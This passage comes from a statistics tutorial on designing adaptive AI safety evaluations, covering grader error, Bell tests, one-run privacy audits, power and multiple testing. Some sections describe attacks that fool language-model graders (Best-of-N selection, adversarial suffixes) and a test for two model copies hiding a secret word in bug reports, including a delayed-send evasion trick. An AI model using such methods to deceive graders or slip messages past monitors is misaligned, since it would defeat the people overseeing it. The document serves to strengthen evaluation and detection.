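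Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, handle the same uncertainty for the opposite null hypothesis, that a model fails too often. They estimate a grader's error rates from a small set of human labels and adjust the threshold to allow for errors in those estimates. Their method uses a normal approximation, so it controls the false-positive rate only approximately, with an error that shrinks as the samples grow. They suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds for very small labeled sets and rare failures. For 3 mistakes in 100, the usual normal formula gives an upper bound of 0.063, well below the exact Clopper–Pearson bound of 0.085. They also warn against choosing a grader on the same labels that later measure its errors, because the chosen grader will tend to look better than it is.

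If the developer's claim allows some harmful outputs, the evaluator has to combine both sources of success. Let *p* be the cap on truly harmful outputs and *f* the cap on the grader's false flags. Even if the grader catches every harmful output, the probability of a flag is at most

$$p + (1-p)f.$$

With *p* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.085, the combined cap is 0.177, and the threshold for 20 trials at the 0.025 level rises to 8. An evaluator who used this grader in the running example but kept the threshold at 5 would count the grader's mistakes as evidence against the system.

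The controls should also come from the system under test, because grader errors vary between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that are each truly harmful half the time and a grader that is 80% accurate on both. The grader overcounts harm in one system and undercounts it in the other, so the measured rates average 60% and 46%. The same paper also cites a study in which two graders often misread a safe behavior of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this mistake on other models.

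### Prompts that fool the grader

The confidence bound deals with having only 100 controls. It doesn't deal with the fact that an attacker won't choose prompts at random.

Suppose the system never does anything harmful, and the grader's true error rate on random harmless outputs is exactly 3%, because 3% of prompts lead to outputs that it always flags. The evaluator tries prompts at random until the grader flags an output, then keeps using that prompt. The count reaches 5 if the first flag comes by trial 16, which happens 39% of the time, so even the cautious threshold of 5 gives far too many false positives. The 3% is a marginal bound, which averages over random prompts, but the test needs a cap that holds on each trial whatever the earlier results were. More controls would not help, since they would only estimate the average more precisely.

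Recent evidence suggests this is a practical problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four language-model graders with more than 6,000 human labels on outputs from attacks against four open-weight models. The graders performed only slightly better than chance on average on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. One grader's accuracy on plain harmful requests was 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model.

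Some of the attacks unintentionally select for grader errors. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 randomly altered attempts at the same request and keeps the output that a grader scores as most harmful. With so many attempts, the grader is likely to score at least one harmless output as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected the reported success rates by multiplying them by the share of flagged outputs that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least successful.

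In this study, people labeled only outputs that another automatic grader had already flagged. This excluded the many plain refusals that any grader gets right, so the results don't mean that graders are wrong about half of all outputs. But an adaptive attacker who follows a grader's verdicts produces a similar selection of outputs. This makes the study a better guide to errors in an adaptive evaluation than a test on random controls would be.

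*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested graders against deliberate manipulation. Optimized attacks with long suffixes could substantially inflate a grader's scores, and how well a grader resisted depended heavily on the grading model and the wording of its instructions. An error rate measured with one set of instructions therefore can't justify a cap when the instructions are different.

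Adding graders has limited value because they can make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that on some kinds of request, the graders agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Hiding the verdicts from the attacker prevents it from deliberately selecting for grader errors, but attacks can still produce strange outputs that confuse a grader by accident.

For a short evaluation, the best remedy is to have a person check every flagged output and count only the harmful ones. In the running example, that is at most 20 outputs. The check can only lower the count, so it can't add false alarms. The cap then depends on the person's mistakes instead of the grader's, and the attacker can't select for those mistakes without seeing the person's decisions.

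Human review is too expensive for very long evaluations. In *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, Cho and Sun (2026) propose harder controls for a related problem, in which a system revises its own work until a grader's score seems high enough to release it. They collect failed outputs that received high scores and measure how extreme a new score is compared with this pool. A safety evaluator could do the same with harmless outputs that earlier attackers had used to fool the grader.

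Cho and Sun's guarantee depends on a condition that the data can't fully verify. Roughly, scores on tasks the system can't solve must be no more extreme than those in the pool. For the safety evaluator, this means the new attacker must be no better at fooling the grader than the attackers who supplied the controls. This is much more plausible than assuming that an attacker picks prompts at random, but a new kind of attack could still make it false.

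### Repeated prompts and small pools

The signed statement in the running example gives each permitted attack a probability of success, which comes from randomness in the system's replies. Some systems are deterministic, meaning they always give the same reply to the same input. Against such a system, each attack works either always or never, so a cap of 0.1 on every attack can hold only if no attack works.

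A developer of such a system might claim instead that at most 10% of prompts in some large population work. This gives a cap of 0.1 only if the evaluator draws a new prompt at random for each trial. If the evaluator draws four prompts and runs each five times, a single working prompt produces 5 successes in the 20 trials. The chance of drawing at least one working prompt is 1 − 0.9⁴, so the false-positive rate is 34%.

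The evaluator in this case has four trials, not twenty. Running each prompt only once solves the problem for exact duplicates. Close paraphrases drawn as a group can cause almost the same problem, so it is better to draw a new group for each trial and use one prompt from it.

Drawing from a small pool without repeating prompts also breaks the cap, as in the earlier example with 200 prompts, because each failure raises the chance of success on the next draw. If 10 of 100 prompts work, that chance rises from 0.1 on the first draw to 0.2 after 50 failures.

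The evaluator doesn't need a cap here because the exact distribution is available. If a pool of *N* prompts contains *K* that work and the evaluator draws *n* of them at random without replacement, the number of successes has a *hypergeometric* distribution:

$$P(X = k) = \frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose *n* prompts from the pool, and the numerator is the number of those choices that include exactly *k* working ones. For 20 draws from the pool of 100, the chance of 5 or more successes is 2.5%, compared with 4.3% for the binomial distribution, and the threshold at the 0.05 level is 5 for both. For 50 draws, the hypergeometric threshold is 8 and the binomial threshold is 10, so the correct formula also makes the test more powerful.

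This calculation is valid only if the evaluator draws prompts at random. An evaluator who sees that a prompt about chemistry worked and then picks the other chemistry prompts is no longer sampling at random. The easiest safeguard is to shuffle the pool once before the evaluation and use the prompts in that order.

### The cost of a wrong cap

A small error in the cap can cause a large error in the false-positive rate. The table keeps the running example's 20 trials and threshold of 5, and varies only the success rate that a compliant system can actually reach.

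| True cap | False-positive rate at threshold 5 | Threshold needed at the 0.05 level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4.3% | 5 |
| 0.12 | 8.3% | 6 |
| 0.15 | 17% | 7 |
| 0.20 | 37% | 8 |

When the true cap is 0.15 instead of 0.1, the false-positive rate almost quadruples, to 17%. An alarm requires five successes, and each is now 50% more likely. Failures become less likely, but this offsets only part of the increase.

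More trials make the problem worse. With 200 trials and a cap of 0.1, the alarm threshold at the 0.05 level is 28 successes. A system with a true rate of 0.15 averages 30 successes and sets off the alarm about two thirds of the time. If the claim under test was that the success rate is at most 0.1, these alarms are correct, and the extra trials helped detect the excess. If the 0.1 was a poor measurement of a harmless system's success rate, the alarms are false, and the larger sample makes them look more convincing.

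When the cap is open to dispute, the evaluator can report the highest cap that the result would reject. At the 0.05 level, 5 successes in 20 trials reject any cap up to 0.104, so a critic who thinks the cap should be 0.11 has no reason to accept the alarm. Six successes would raise that limit to 0.139, and seven would raise it to 0.177.

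## Two tests whose cap comes from randomisation

A critic can always insist that a cap of 0.1 on the rate of harmful outputs should have been 0.11, but has much less to dispute when the cap is the chance of guessing the evaluator's secret coin flip. Physicists use a cap of this kind to test whether ordinary local causes can explain the behavior of entangled particles. Computer scientists use one to test whether a training algorithm protects the privacy of the people in its data. Neither group has to assume that trials are independent.

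### The CHSH game

The CHSH game is named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. Two players, Alice and Bob, agree on a strategy and then separate. In each round, a referee flips a fair coin for each player to choose that player's question, 0 or 1. Each player answers 0 or 1 without knowing the other's question. They win if their answers match, unless both questions are 1, in which case their answers must differ.

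No strategy wins on all four question pairs. If the players always win when Alice's question is 0, both of Bob's possible answers must equal her answer to 0. If they also win when Alice gets 1 and Bob gets 0, her answer to 1 must equal Bob's answers too. All four answers are then the same, so the players lose when both questions are 1. They can therefore win on at most three of the four equally likely pairs, for example by always answering 0. Choosing a strategy at random doesn't help, because the average win rate of several strategies is no higher than that of the best one.

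In the physical version, a source sends one particle of a pair to each of two distant measuring stations. The question decides which of two measurements a station makes, and the result is the answer. A *local hidden-variable model* explains each result by the measurement made at that station and by information already there, such as properties the particle carried from the source. The stations are so far apart that even light couldn't carry one station's question to the other before the other produces its result. Any such model is therefore a strategy for Alice and Bob and wins with probability at most 3/4. With entangled particles, quantum mechanics allows a winning probability of up to (2 + √2)/4, or about 85.4%. *Bell nonlocality with a single shot* (Araújo, Hirsch and Quintino, 2020) compares this limit with the 3/4.

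The cap holds even if the particles leave a record of every earlier question and answer that is available to later particles. Their next strategy can depend on this record, but every strategy loses on at least one question pair, and the record contains no information about the next two coin tosses. The chance of winning is therefore still at most 3/4, whatever has happened before. Each round of the game is a trial with a cap of 0.75, and a win is a success that counts against the local hidden-variable model.

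### The Delft test

In 2015, a team in Delft ran the first Bell test without the loopholes that had left earlier ones open to dispute. They won 196 of 245 trials, or 80%. Elkouss and Wehner calculated the p-value from the binomial tail, with a cap slightly above 3/4 because real random number generators are never perfectly fair.

Suppose that each generator can favor one value by at most *τ*, so that even its rarer value has probability at least 1/2 − *τ*. The rarest question pair then has probability at least (1/2 − *τ*)², and every strategy loses on at least one pair. The chance of winning is therefore at most

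$$1 - \left(\tfrac12 - \tau\right)^2 = \tfrac34 + \tau - \tau^2.$$

In the Delft experiment, *τ* was about 0.00001, which barely moves the cap. The p-value was about 0.039, a narrow rejection at the 0.05 level, since one win fewer would have given 0.054. If the generators had a bias of 0.01, the same 196 wins would have given a p-value of 0.08, so the result depends on how well the team knew the generators' bias.

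The traditional analysis assumes that the trials are independent and that the number of wins follows a bell curve. The 196 wins are 1.81 standard deviations above the 183.75 that a model at the cap would average, which gives a p-value of 0.035. The binomial p-value is 0.039, and the difference comes from the bell-curve approximation, because allowing for memory doesn't raise the binomial p-value.

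Earlier researchers allowed for memory with general inequalities that are looser than the binomial tail. Physicists usually convert the win rate into *S* = 8 × (win rate − 1/2), which is 2 at the local limit and averages at most 2.83 under quantum mechanics. The Delft result is *S* = 2.4. Elkouss and Wehner calculated how large *S* would have had to be for two of the general inequalities to give the same p-value. The second column of the table shows the results of applying those inequalities to the actual 196 wins.

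| Method | Bound on the p-value for 196 wins | *S* needed for a bound of 0.039 | Wins needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial tail | 0.039 | 2.40 | 196 |
| McDiarmid | 0.18 | 2.54 | about 200 |
| Azuma–Hoeffding | 0.58 | 2.98 | about 214 |

A test based on the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality would not have found the Delft data significant. Even ideal quantum devices, which average about 209 wins in 245 trials, would usually have fallen short of significance on this test. The team would have needed many more trials to make up for the weak bound.

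### Attempts that never become trials

Attempts to entangle two distant particles often fail, so the Delft team used an *event-ready* scheme, which adds a third station between the two that hold the particles. After each attempt, this station produces a tag of 1 if it detects that the particles are entangled and 0 if it doesn't. Only attempts tagged 1 count as trials.

The null hypothesis gives the hidden-variable model full control over the third station, which may use the entire history and any number of attempts. The station might, for example, announce a trial only when the particles carry particular strategies. But every strategy wins with probability at most 3/4 as long as the station's decision is independent of the questions, so the cap holds for the announced trials even though most of the data is discarded. The p-value depends only on the 245 trials, however many attempts came before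 them.

The scheme would fail if information about the questions could reach the station before it produced its tag. The particles could then always answer 0, and the station could reject every attempt in which both questions were 1, so all the remaining trials would be wins. The team therefore kept the station too far away for that information to arrive in time.

Elkouss and Wehner point out that only the 3/4 is specific to local hidden variables. A skeptic who suspects that a little information leaks between the stations can calculate the highest chance of winning with that leak and use it as the cap in the same formula. The p-value will be higher, but the proof about memory still applies.

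### Counting wins and keeping trials apart

A cap on each trial's success rate protects the total count of wins, but not every statistic calculated from the same data. Physicists traditionally estimated four success rates, one for each question pair, and added them. Barrett, Collins and colleagues (2002), in *Quantum nonlocality, Bell inequalities and the memory loophole*, found that a model with memory can push this sum above its local limit on average.

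It can do so because the four rates have different denominators. If a question pair has already come up *n* times, losing instead of winning on its next appearance lowers its rate by 1/(*n* + 1). A loss therefore lowers the rate least on the pair that has come up most often. A model with memory can keep track of the questions and always use a strategy that loses on that pair. The gain shrinks as the number of trials grows, so Barrett and colleagues didn't think it undermined the large experiments of the time. The plain count of wins doesn't have this weakness, because losing instead of winning always lowers it by one.

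The trials also have to happen one after another. If Alice and Bob each receive their questions for two rounds at once, they can coordinate across rounds. Suppose Alice answers 0 in both rounds unless both of her questions are 1, in which case she answers 0 and 1. Bob also answers 0 in both rounds unless both of his questions are 1, in which case he answers 1 and 0. They win both rounds for 10 of the 16 combinations of questions, or 62.5% of the time. Under a cap of 3/4, they would win both at most 9/16 of the time, or 56.25%. Barrett and colleagues call this the simultaneous measurement loophole, and it affects even the plain count of wins.

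An evaluator who runs 20 trials in parallel should therefore check that the system can't see the other trials' inputs during any one trial. But privacy researchers have found a test in which all the trials run at once and the binomial bound still holds.

### What a privacy audit tests

A model can memorize parts of its training data, and someone who studies the model may be able to tell whose data it contains. *Differential privacy* limits how much anyone can learn this way. A randomized algorithm *M* satisfies (*ε*, *δ*)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets *x* and *x′* that differ by one person's data and any set *S* of possible outputs,

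$$P(M(x) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(x') \in S) + \delta.$$

With *δ* = 0 and *ε* = 1, adding or removing one person can make any output at most 2.72 times as likely. A smaller *ε* means stronger privacy, and at *ε* = 0 the output carries no information about any one person. A positive *δ* allows rare outputs to break the limit.

The designer of a private algorithm proves an upper limit on *ε*. The proof may contain a mistake, or the software may not match the proof, so an audit looks for evidence that *ε* is larger than claimed. Traditional audits train a model hundreds or thousands of times, with and without one example, to see whether the results differ by more than the claimed *ε* allows. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) shows how to audit the algorithm by training only once.

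The auditor starts with *m* training examples called *canaries* and flips a fair coin for each. Heads puts the canary into the training data and tails leaves it out. The rest of the training data stays the same. After training, the auditor gives each canary a score that should be higher if the model was trained on it. One such score is how much training reduced the model's error on that canary. The auditor then guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were in the data and the lowest-scoring ones were out, and abstains on those in the middle. Finally, the auditor counts how many guesses match the coin flips.

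Each guess is a trial and each correct guess is a success. If the algorithm is as private as its designer claims, the auditor can't be right too often.

### Why each guess has a cap

Let *δ* be 0 for now. Consider one canary, and suppose that we know the model that came out of training and the coins for all the canaries that come earlier in some numbered list. Let *A* be the probability of getting this model if the canary was in the data, given those earlier coins, and let *B* be the probability if it was out. Before training, the two cases were equally likely, so Bayes' rule gives

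$$P(\text{in} \mid \text{model, earlier coins}) = \frac{A}{A+B} = \frac{1}{1 + B/A} \le \frac{1}{1+e^{-\varepsilon}} = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

The inequality holds because differential privacy requires *A* to be at most e^*ε* times *B*. This is true for every setting of the later coins, so it's also true on average over them. Swapping *A* and *B* gives the same limit for the probability that the canary was out. So either guess by the auditor is correct with probability at most e^*ε*/(1 + e^*ε*).

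That limit is the cap, which is 0.5 at *ε* = 0, where the auditor can only guess at random, and 0.731 at *ε* = 1. At *ε* = ln 3 (about 1.1), it is exactly 0.75, the same as in the CHSH game.

The proof conditions on the trained model because all the guesses depend on it. Once the model is fixed, the guesses are fixed too, and only the coins are still uncertain. The proof can then consider the coins one at a time. Each guess's probability of being correct has the same cap given the earlier coins, so binomial domination applies to the number of correct guesses.

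The "history" here is a device for the proof. The canaries all went into the same training run, and the auditor guessed after seeing all the scores, so nothing happened to one canary before another. The definition of a cap requires only that the limit hold at every step in some order, and here any order works.

In the simultaneous CHSH game, the local players beat the cap by making their wins occur together. An algorithm might try the same thing by publishing either all of the coins correctly or all of them reversed, each with probability 1/2. Each guess copied from the published list would then be right half the time, but the guesses would all be right or all be wrong together. Differential privacy rules this out because changing one coin would make the published list impossible, whereas the definition allows the list's probability to change only by a factor of e^*ε*. The local players in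 the CHSH game face no comparable restriction on how they combine questions from different rounds.

### Randomized response

Steinke and colleagues also identified the worst-case null model, *randomized response*, which is a method survey researchers use to ask embarrassing questions. Each respondent privately uses a random device to decide whether to give the true answer or the opposite one. Nobody else can be sure whether a particular "yes" is true, but the researcher can still estimate the proportion of respondents whose true answer is "yes".

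For an audit, the corresponding algorithm publishes each canary's coin correctly with probability e^*ε*/(1 + e^*ε*), independently for each canary. A correct coin is exactly e^*ε* times as likely as an incorrect one, so the algorithm only just meets the definition. An auditor who copies the published coins guesses each one correctly with probability equal to the cap, independently of the others, so the number of correct guesses follows the binomial distribution exactly. An audit that has to work for every private algorithm therefore can't use a tighter bound.

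Unlike randomized response, real training algorithms mix all the examples into one model, which usually makes the coins much harder to guess.

### Testing a claim of *ε* = 1

Suppose a designer claims *ε* = 1 with *δ* = 0, and an auditor makes 100 guesses. If the algorithm meets the claim, the auditor gets at most 73.1 guesses right on average. The chance of 80 or more correct guesses is at most 7.2%, and the chance of 81 or more is at most 4.4%, so the threshold at the 0.05 level is 81.

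If the algorithm is really randomized response with *ε* = 2, each guess is correct with probability 0.88 and the audit rejects the claim 98.6% of the time. For a real training algorithm with the same *ε*, the audit's power could be far lower.

The auditor can also report the largest *ε* that the result rejects, which is a 95% confidence lower bound on the true value. The table compares this bound with a simple estimate that treats the observed share of correct guesses as the cap.

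| Correct guesses out of 100 | Simple estimate of *ε* | Lower bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1.45 | 1.01 |
| 90 | 2.20 | 1.6 |
| 100 | infinite | 3.5 |

With 100 guesses, an auditor can't reject a claim of *ε* = 4 even if every guess is correct, because an algorithm at that limit would produce a perfect score 16% of the time. The auditor would need at least 166 guesses, all correct.

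A positive *δ* complicates the test. With some small probability, the algorithm may produce an output that gives canaries away completely. The proof treats these as free correct guesses and shows that their expected number is at most 2*mδ*. Let *f*(*v*) be the binomial probability of at least *v* correct guesses. The p-value is then at most

$$f(v) + 2m\delta \,\max_{i \ge 1} \frac{f(v-i) - f(v)}{i}.$$

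The fraction is the amount by which *i* free guesses would raise the chance of reaching *v*, divided by *i*. The maximum covers the case where the algorithm uses its free guesses in the most harmful way.

For 81 correct guesses about 100 canaries with *δ* = 0.00001, the extra term is only 0.0001. But the term grows with the total number of canaries, including those on which the auditor abstains. If the auditor had picked the best 100 guesses from 100,000 canaries, the term would be 0.14 and the p-value would rise to 0.18. The term has to grow because an algorithm's rare failures could be concentrated on the canaries that the auditor guesses.

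### What the audits found

Steinke and colleagues tested their method on an image classifier trained with DP-SGD, the standard method for private training, which limits each example's influence and adds random noise. They used 5,000 canaries in a training set of 50,000 images. In their strongest test, the auditor saw the model after every training step and could insert artificial canaries, each of which affected a different part of the model.

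| *ε* according to the proof | Cap on each guess | Lower bound from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.8 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 3.5 |

None of these results contradicts the proof. A lower bound above 4 in the third row would have revealed a mistake in the proof or the software. The actual bound of 1.8 means the true *ε* is probably at least 1.8 and could be as high as 4.

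The 95% confidence level is somewhat optimistic because Steinke and colleagues tried several numbers of guesses and reported the one that gave the highest bound. They acknowledge that this amounts to running several tests on the same data, and suggest using separate data to choose the number of guesses.

Weak attacks explain only part of the gap between 1.8 and 4. In an idealized example, Steinke and colleagues added random noise of a known size to each of 100,000 coins, so that the exact privacy level was *ε* = 4.38 at *δ* = 0.00001. The best available bound was 2.675, from 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510. Guessing more often would have reduced the random error but lowered the accuracy, because the additional guesses would have been on less certain cases.

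The audit was much weaker when the auditor could insert only ordinary images and see only the final model. Adding more canaries sometimes made the bound worse, perhaps because the model couldn't memorize them all. Adding other training data weakened the audit further.

### What a single run can miss

*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2026) explains why even the best possible auditor misses some violations. It describes three simple algorithms that offer no differential privacy (their *ε* is infinite), but that an auditor can hardly distinguish from perfectly private ones in a single run.

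One algorithm publishes a single randomly chosen example from its dataset. The auditor can be certain about that example but knows nothing about the others. One certain guess isn't enough for a rejection, since the auditor would guess correctly half the time even if the algorithm were perfectly private. If the auditor makes many more guesses, almost all of them are coin tosses.

Another algorithm publishes its whole dataset with a small probability and otherwise publishes nothing. If that probability is 1%, 99 audits in 100 find no evidence of a leak. An audit that runs the algorithm once can't avoid this, and even one that repeats it would need luck or many runs to catch the leak.

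The last algorithm takes a list of bits and publishes only whether the number of ones is odd or even. Someone who knows every bit except one can work out the missing bit, so the algorithm violates differential privacy as badly as possible. But the auditor knows none of the bits in advance, and the published result doesn't help with any single guess. Keinan and colleagues call this *interference* and consider it the main barrier to auditing real training algorithms in one run. Steinke and colleagues gave their artificial canaries separate positions to reduce interference.

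None of this makes the audit produce more false positives, because the cap still holds for private algorithms. The problem is low power, so an auditor who finds no violation has learned less than the number of guesses might suggest.

### When nobody flipped the coins

Outsiders often want to audit a model that a company has already trained. They can't add canaries, but they may know some texts that were in the training data and others that weren't. In *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) ask whether knowing these texts is enough for an audit. They compare the earlier audits to randomized medical trials and their own to an observational study, in which nobody assigned the treatment at random.

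In one of their examples, the known training texts are books published before 2020, and the other texts are books published after 2023. An auditor can tell the two groups apart by their vocabulary and topics without looking at the model. Even if the model always gives the same output and so reveals nothing, a naive audit will still reject a true claim of *ε* = 0, because the auditor's guesses are far more accurate than that claim allows.

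Steinke and colleagues' general theorem shows what happens to the cap when the coins are unfair. If a text has probability *π* of being in the training data before anyone looks at the model, a guess of "in" is correct with probability at most

$$\frac{\pi e^{\varepsilon}}{\pi e^{\varepsilon} + 1 - \pi}.$$

For *π* = 0.5, this is the familiar cap. For *π* = 0.9, the cap is 0.9 at *ε* = 0 and 0.96 at *ε* = 1, so a high score is weak evidence of a leak.

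Cebere and colleagues estimate *π* for each text from its features. Statisticians call this estimate a *propensity score*. They propose two ways to use it. One treats the difference between the groups as a separate leak and removes its contribution from the total, which can be overly cautious when the groups differ a lot. The other adjusts the guess for each text separately. They tested these corrections on image and text models, including a small GPT-2, and obtained useful lower bounds when the two groups overlapped enough.

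This makes audits possible where they weren't before, but the cap now depends on estimated propensity scores, and if those are wrong, the test is wrong too. The auditors allow for random error in the estimates and reject propensity score models that fit badly, but they can't check the scores as directly as they could check a coin.

### Secret draws in an AI evaluation

An evaluator of AI systems can use the same randomized design to test whether information gets through. Suppose two copies of a model work together, and the first may send the second only bug reports. The evaluator wants to know whether the reports can carry a secret. Before each trial, the evaluator draws one of ten code words at random and shows it to the first copy. The second copy then reads the first copy's bug report and guesses the word.

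If the reports carry no information about the words, the random draw caps each guess's chance of being correct at 0.1, as in the running example. Five correct guesses in 20 are therefore enough to reject the claim that no information gets through, and no grader has to judge whether an output is harmful.

The evaluator must make a new random draw for each trial. Suppose the evaluator instead drew one word for the whole evaluation and told the second copy after each guess whether it was right. A copy that received no information from the reports could try the ten words in turn, find the right one by the tenth trial and repeat it. It would make at least 11 correct guesses, so a false alarm would be certain. A schedule that uses every word exactly twice also breaks the cap if the second copy learns the words as it goes, because it can track which ones are left.

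The word also has to be independent of everything else in the trial. If some words always came with a task about databases and others with a task about graphics, the second copy could use the subject of an innocent bug report as a clue to the word. This is the same problem as with the books from different years, and drawing the word separately from the task solves it.

A longer word list lowers the cap. Araújo and colleagues showed that a Bell experiment could, in principle, reject local hidden variables with one win in one trial, if the game were hard enough for local players and easy enough for quantum ones. Their constructions need unreasonably large quantum states, but an evaluator only needs to add words to the list. With 1,000 words and 20 trials, the chance of at least one lucky guess is 2%, so one correct guess is enough to raise an alarm.

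A long list works well for detecting a channel that can carry the whole word, but poorly for detecting a narrower one. Suppose each report can carry one bit, which halves the list of possible words. With 1,000 words, the second copy would get at least one right in only 4% of evaluations. With ten words, it would get at least five right in 37% of evaluations. With two words, one bit identifies the answer, so it would get all 20 right, above the threshold of 15 for a cap of 0.5.

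The copies could still avoid detection by sending each word one trial late. The second copy would receive every word, but only after guessing it, so its guesses would be no better than chance. The evaluator can detect this by collecting all 20 guesses at the end, as in the one-run audit, and keeping the words secret until then. If the reports carry no information about the words, each guess is still correct with probability 0.1 given all the reports and the earlier words, so the threshold stays at 5.

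## Choosing the number of trials and the threshold, for one test or several

In the examples so far, the number of trials was already fixed: 20 attacks on an AI system, 245 rounds of the CHSH game, and 100 guesses in a privacy audit. An evaluator planning a test can choose this number, which largely determines whether the test will detect a bad system. An evaluator with several tests to run also has to limit the false alarms across all of them.

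### From a cap to a threshold

Before the first trial, the evaluator fixes alpha, the cap *p*, the number of trials *n* that the budget allows, and a success rate *q* that would be bad enough to be worth detecting. The threshold is then the smallest whole number *k* for which

$$P(\mathrm{Bin}(n,p) \ge k) \le \alpha.$$

If each trial independently succeeds with probability *q*, the power is P(Bin(*n*, *q*) ≥ *k*). If the power is too low, the evaluator increases *n* and recalculates both numbers.

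With a cap of 0.1, an alpha of 0.05 and an alternative of 0.3, 20 trials require a threshold of 5 successes and give 76% power. A threshold of 4 would be too low, because a system at the cap reaches it 13% of the time. With 40 trials, the threshold rises to 8 and the power to 94%. A system at the cap reaches 8 successes 4.2% of the time, but reaches 7 successes 10% of the time.

Whether 76% power is enough depends on how serious it is to miss a bad system. For experiments on how much AI increases people's ability to cause harm, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They recommend at least 95% power, at an alpha of 0.05, against the smallest effect that would matter for safety. In the running example, this takes 41 trials, with the threshold still at 8. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can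 We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, calculated the power of published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings came from tests too weak to support the accompanying policy claims.

The choice of *q* affects the number of trials even more than the choice of power does. For 80% power, the evaluator needs 25 trials against a success rate of 0.3 and roughly 270 against a rate of 0.15.

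The table gives thresholds at the 0.05 level for four caps, with the false-positive rate of a system exactly at the cap in brackets.

| Trials | Cap 0.01 | Cap 0.05 | Cap 0.1 | Cap 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 (0.4%) | 3 (1.2%) | 4 (1.3%) | 6 (2.0%) |
| 20 | 2 (1.7%) | 4 (1.6%) | 5 (4.3%) | 9 (4.1%) |
| 40 | 3 (0.7%) | 5 (4.8%) | 8 (4.2%) | 16 (2.6%) |
| 100 | 4 (1.8%) | 10 (2.8%) | 16 (4.0%) | 33 (4.5%) |

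The rates in brackets are all below 5%, some of them far below, because the threshold has to be a whole number. For the same reason, adding a trial can reduce the power. With 21 trials instead of 20, a system at the cap would reach 5 successes 5.2% of the time, so the threshold has to rise to 6. The power against 0.3 then falls from 76% to 64%, and it doesn't get back above 76% until the evaluator has 24 trials. It therefore helps to calculate the power for a few values of *n* on either side of the budget before choosing one.

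### What the theorem leaves out

Binomial domination limits how often a compliant system sets off the alarm, but doesn't guarantee that a violating system will set it off. The 76% figure is based on the assumption that attempts succeed independently, which adaptive evaluators were trying to avoid.

The power is guaranteed to be at least 76% if every attempt has at least a 0.3 chance of success after every history. By the mirror-image theorem of Mejía and Uribe-Zapata, the count then reaches 5 at least as often as it would with independent trials at 0.3. If 0.3 is only an average, the power can be as low as 12.5%. This happens if one evaluation in eight produces 20 successes and the others produce 4 each. The average is then 6 successes, but only one evaluation in eight raises an alarm.

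A less contrived case is an attacker who needs a good idea. Suppose that in half of all campaigns the attacker finds a promising approach early and then succeeds on 50% of attempts, while in the other half the rate stays at 10%. The average is again 30%, but the power with 20 trials is only 52%. Doubling the campaign to 40 trials leaves the power at 52%, because after 20 trials the attacker either has the idea or isn't going to get it. Switching after 20 trials to a new attacker who knows nothing of the previous attempts raises the power to 74%, with the same 40 trials in total and the same threshold of 8. Kaur's advice to repeat whole campaigns is therefore useful for increasing power, even when a cap makes it unnecessary for controlling false positives.

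Learning from earlier trials can also help. In the earlier example, where one of ten attacks always works, an evaluator who picks an attack at random before each trial rejects the cap only 4.3% of the time, while one who tries the ten in turn and repeats whichever works is certain to reject it.

### Ten campaigns instead of one

Suppose the evaluator runs ten campaigns, one for each of ten systems or one for each of ten families of attack on a single system. Each campaign has 20 trials and a threshold of 5. If the campaigns are independent and every trial's success rate is exactly at the cap, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − 0.043)¹⁰, or 36%.

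The evaluator may well use lessons from earlier campaigns in later ones, but this doesn't raise the 36%, provided the cap holds after every history, including the histories of earlier campaigns. Each campaign then has at most a 4.3% chance of a false alarm, whatever happened in the campaigns before it. The ten campaigns can therefore be treated as ten trials with a cap of 0.043, so binomial domination applies to the number of false alarms. The chance of two or more false alarms is at most 6.7%, and the chance of three or more is at most 0.8%. Three alarms are therefore strong evidence that at least one campaign broke its cap, but they don't show which one.

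To make a claim about a particular campaign, the evaluator needs a stricter threshold. The *Bonferroni correction* divides alpha by the number of tests *m*. It works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their individual chances:

$$P(\text{any false alarm}) \le \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\alpha}{m} = \alpha.$$

This holds regardless of how the tests depend on each other. For ten tests, each test's level is 0.005, and the threshold rises from 5 to 7, which a system at the cap reaches 0.24% of the time. The higher threshold cuts the power against a success rate of 0.3 from 76% to 39%. Running 40 trials in each campaign, with a threshold of 11, raises the power to 69%.

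An evaluator whose ten campaigns test a single claim about one system can avoid the Bonferroni correction by declaring in advance that all 200 trials will go into one count. The theorem still applies, with a threshold of 28 successes, even if the attacker uses most of the trials on whichever attack seems to be working. If every attack family succeeds 15% of the time, the pooled test detects the violation about two thirds of the time, compared with about 20% of the time for ten separate tests at the Bonferroni threshold.

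Pooling works poorly when the problem is concentrated in one family. Suppose one family always works, the other nine never do, and the evaluator gives each 20 trials regardless of results. The pooled count is 20, well below the pooled threshold of 28, but a separate test of the working family has 20 successes, well above its threshold of 7. The evaluator should either test the families separately or let the attacker concentrate on what works, rather than pool results from a fixed, even split of trials.

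### Any false alarm, or a share of them

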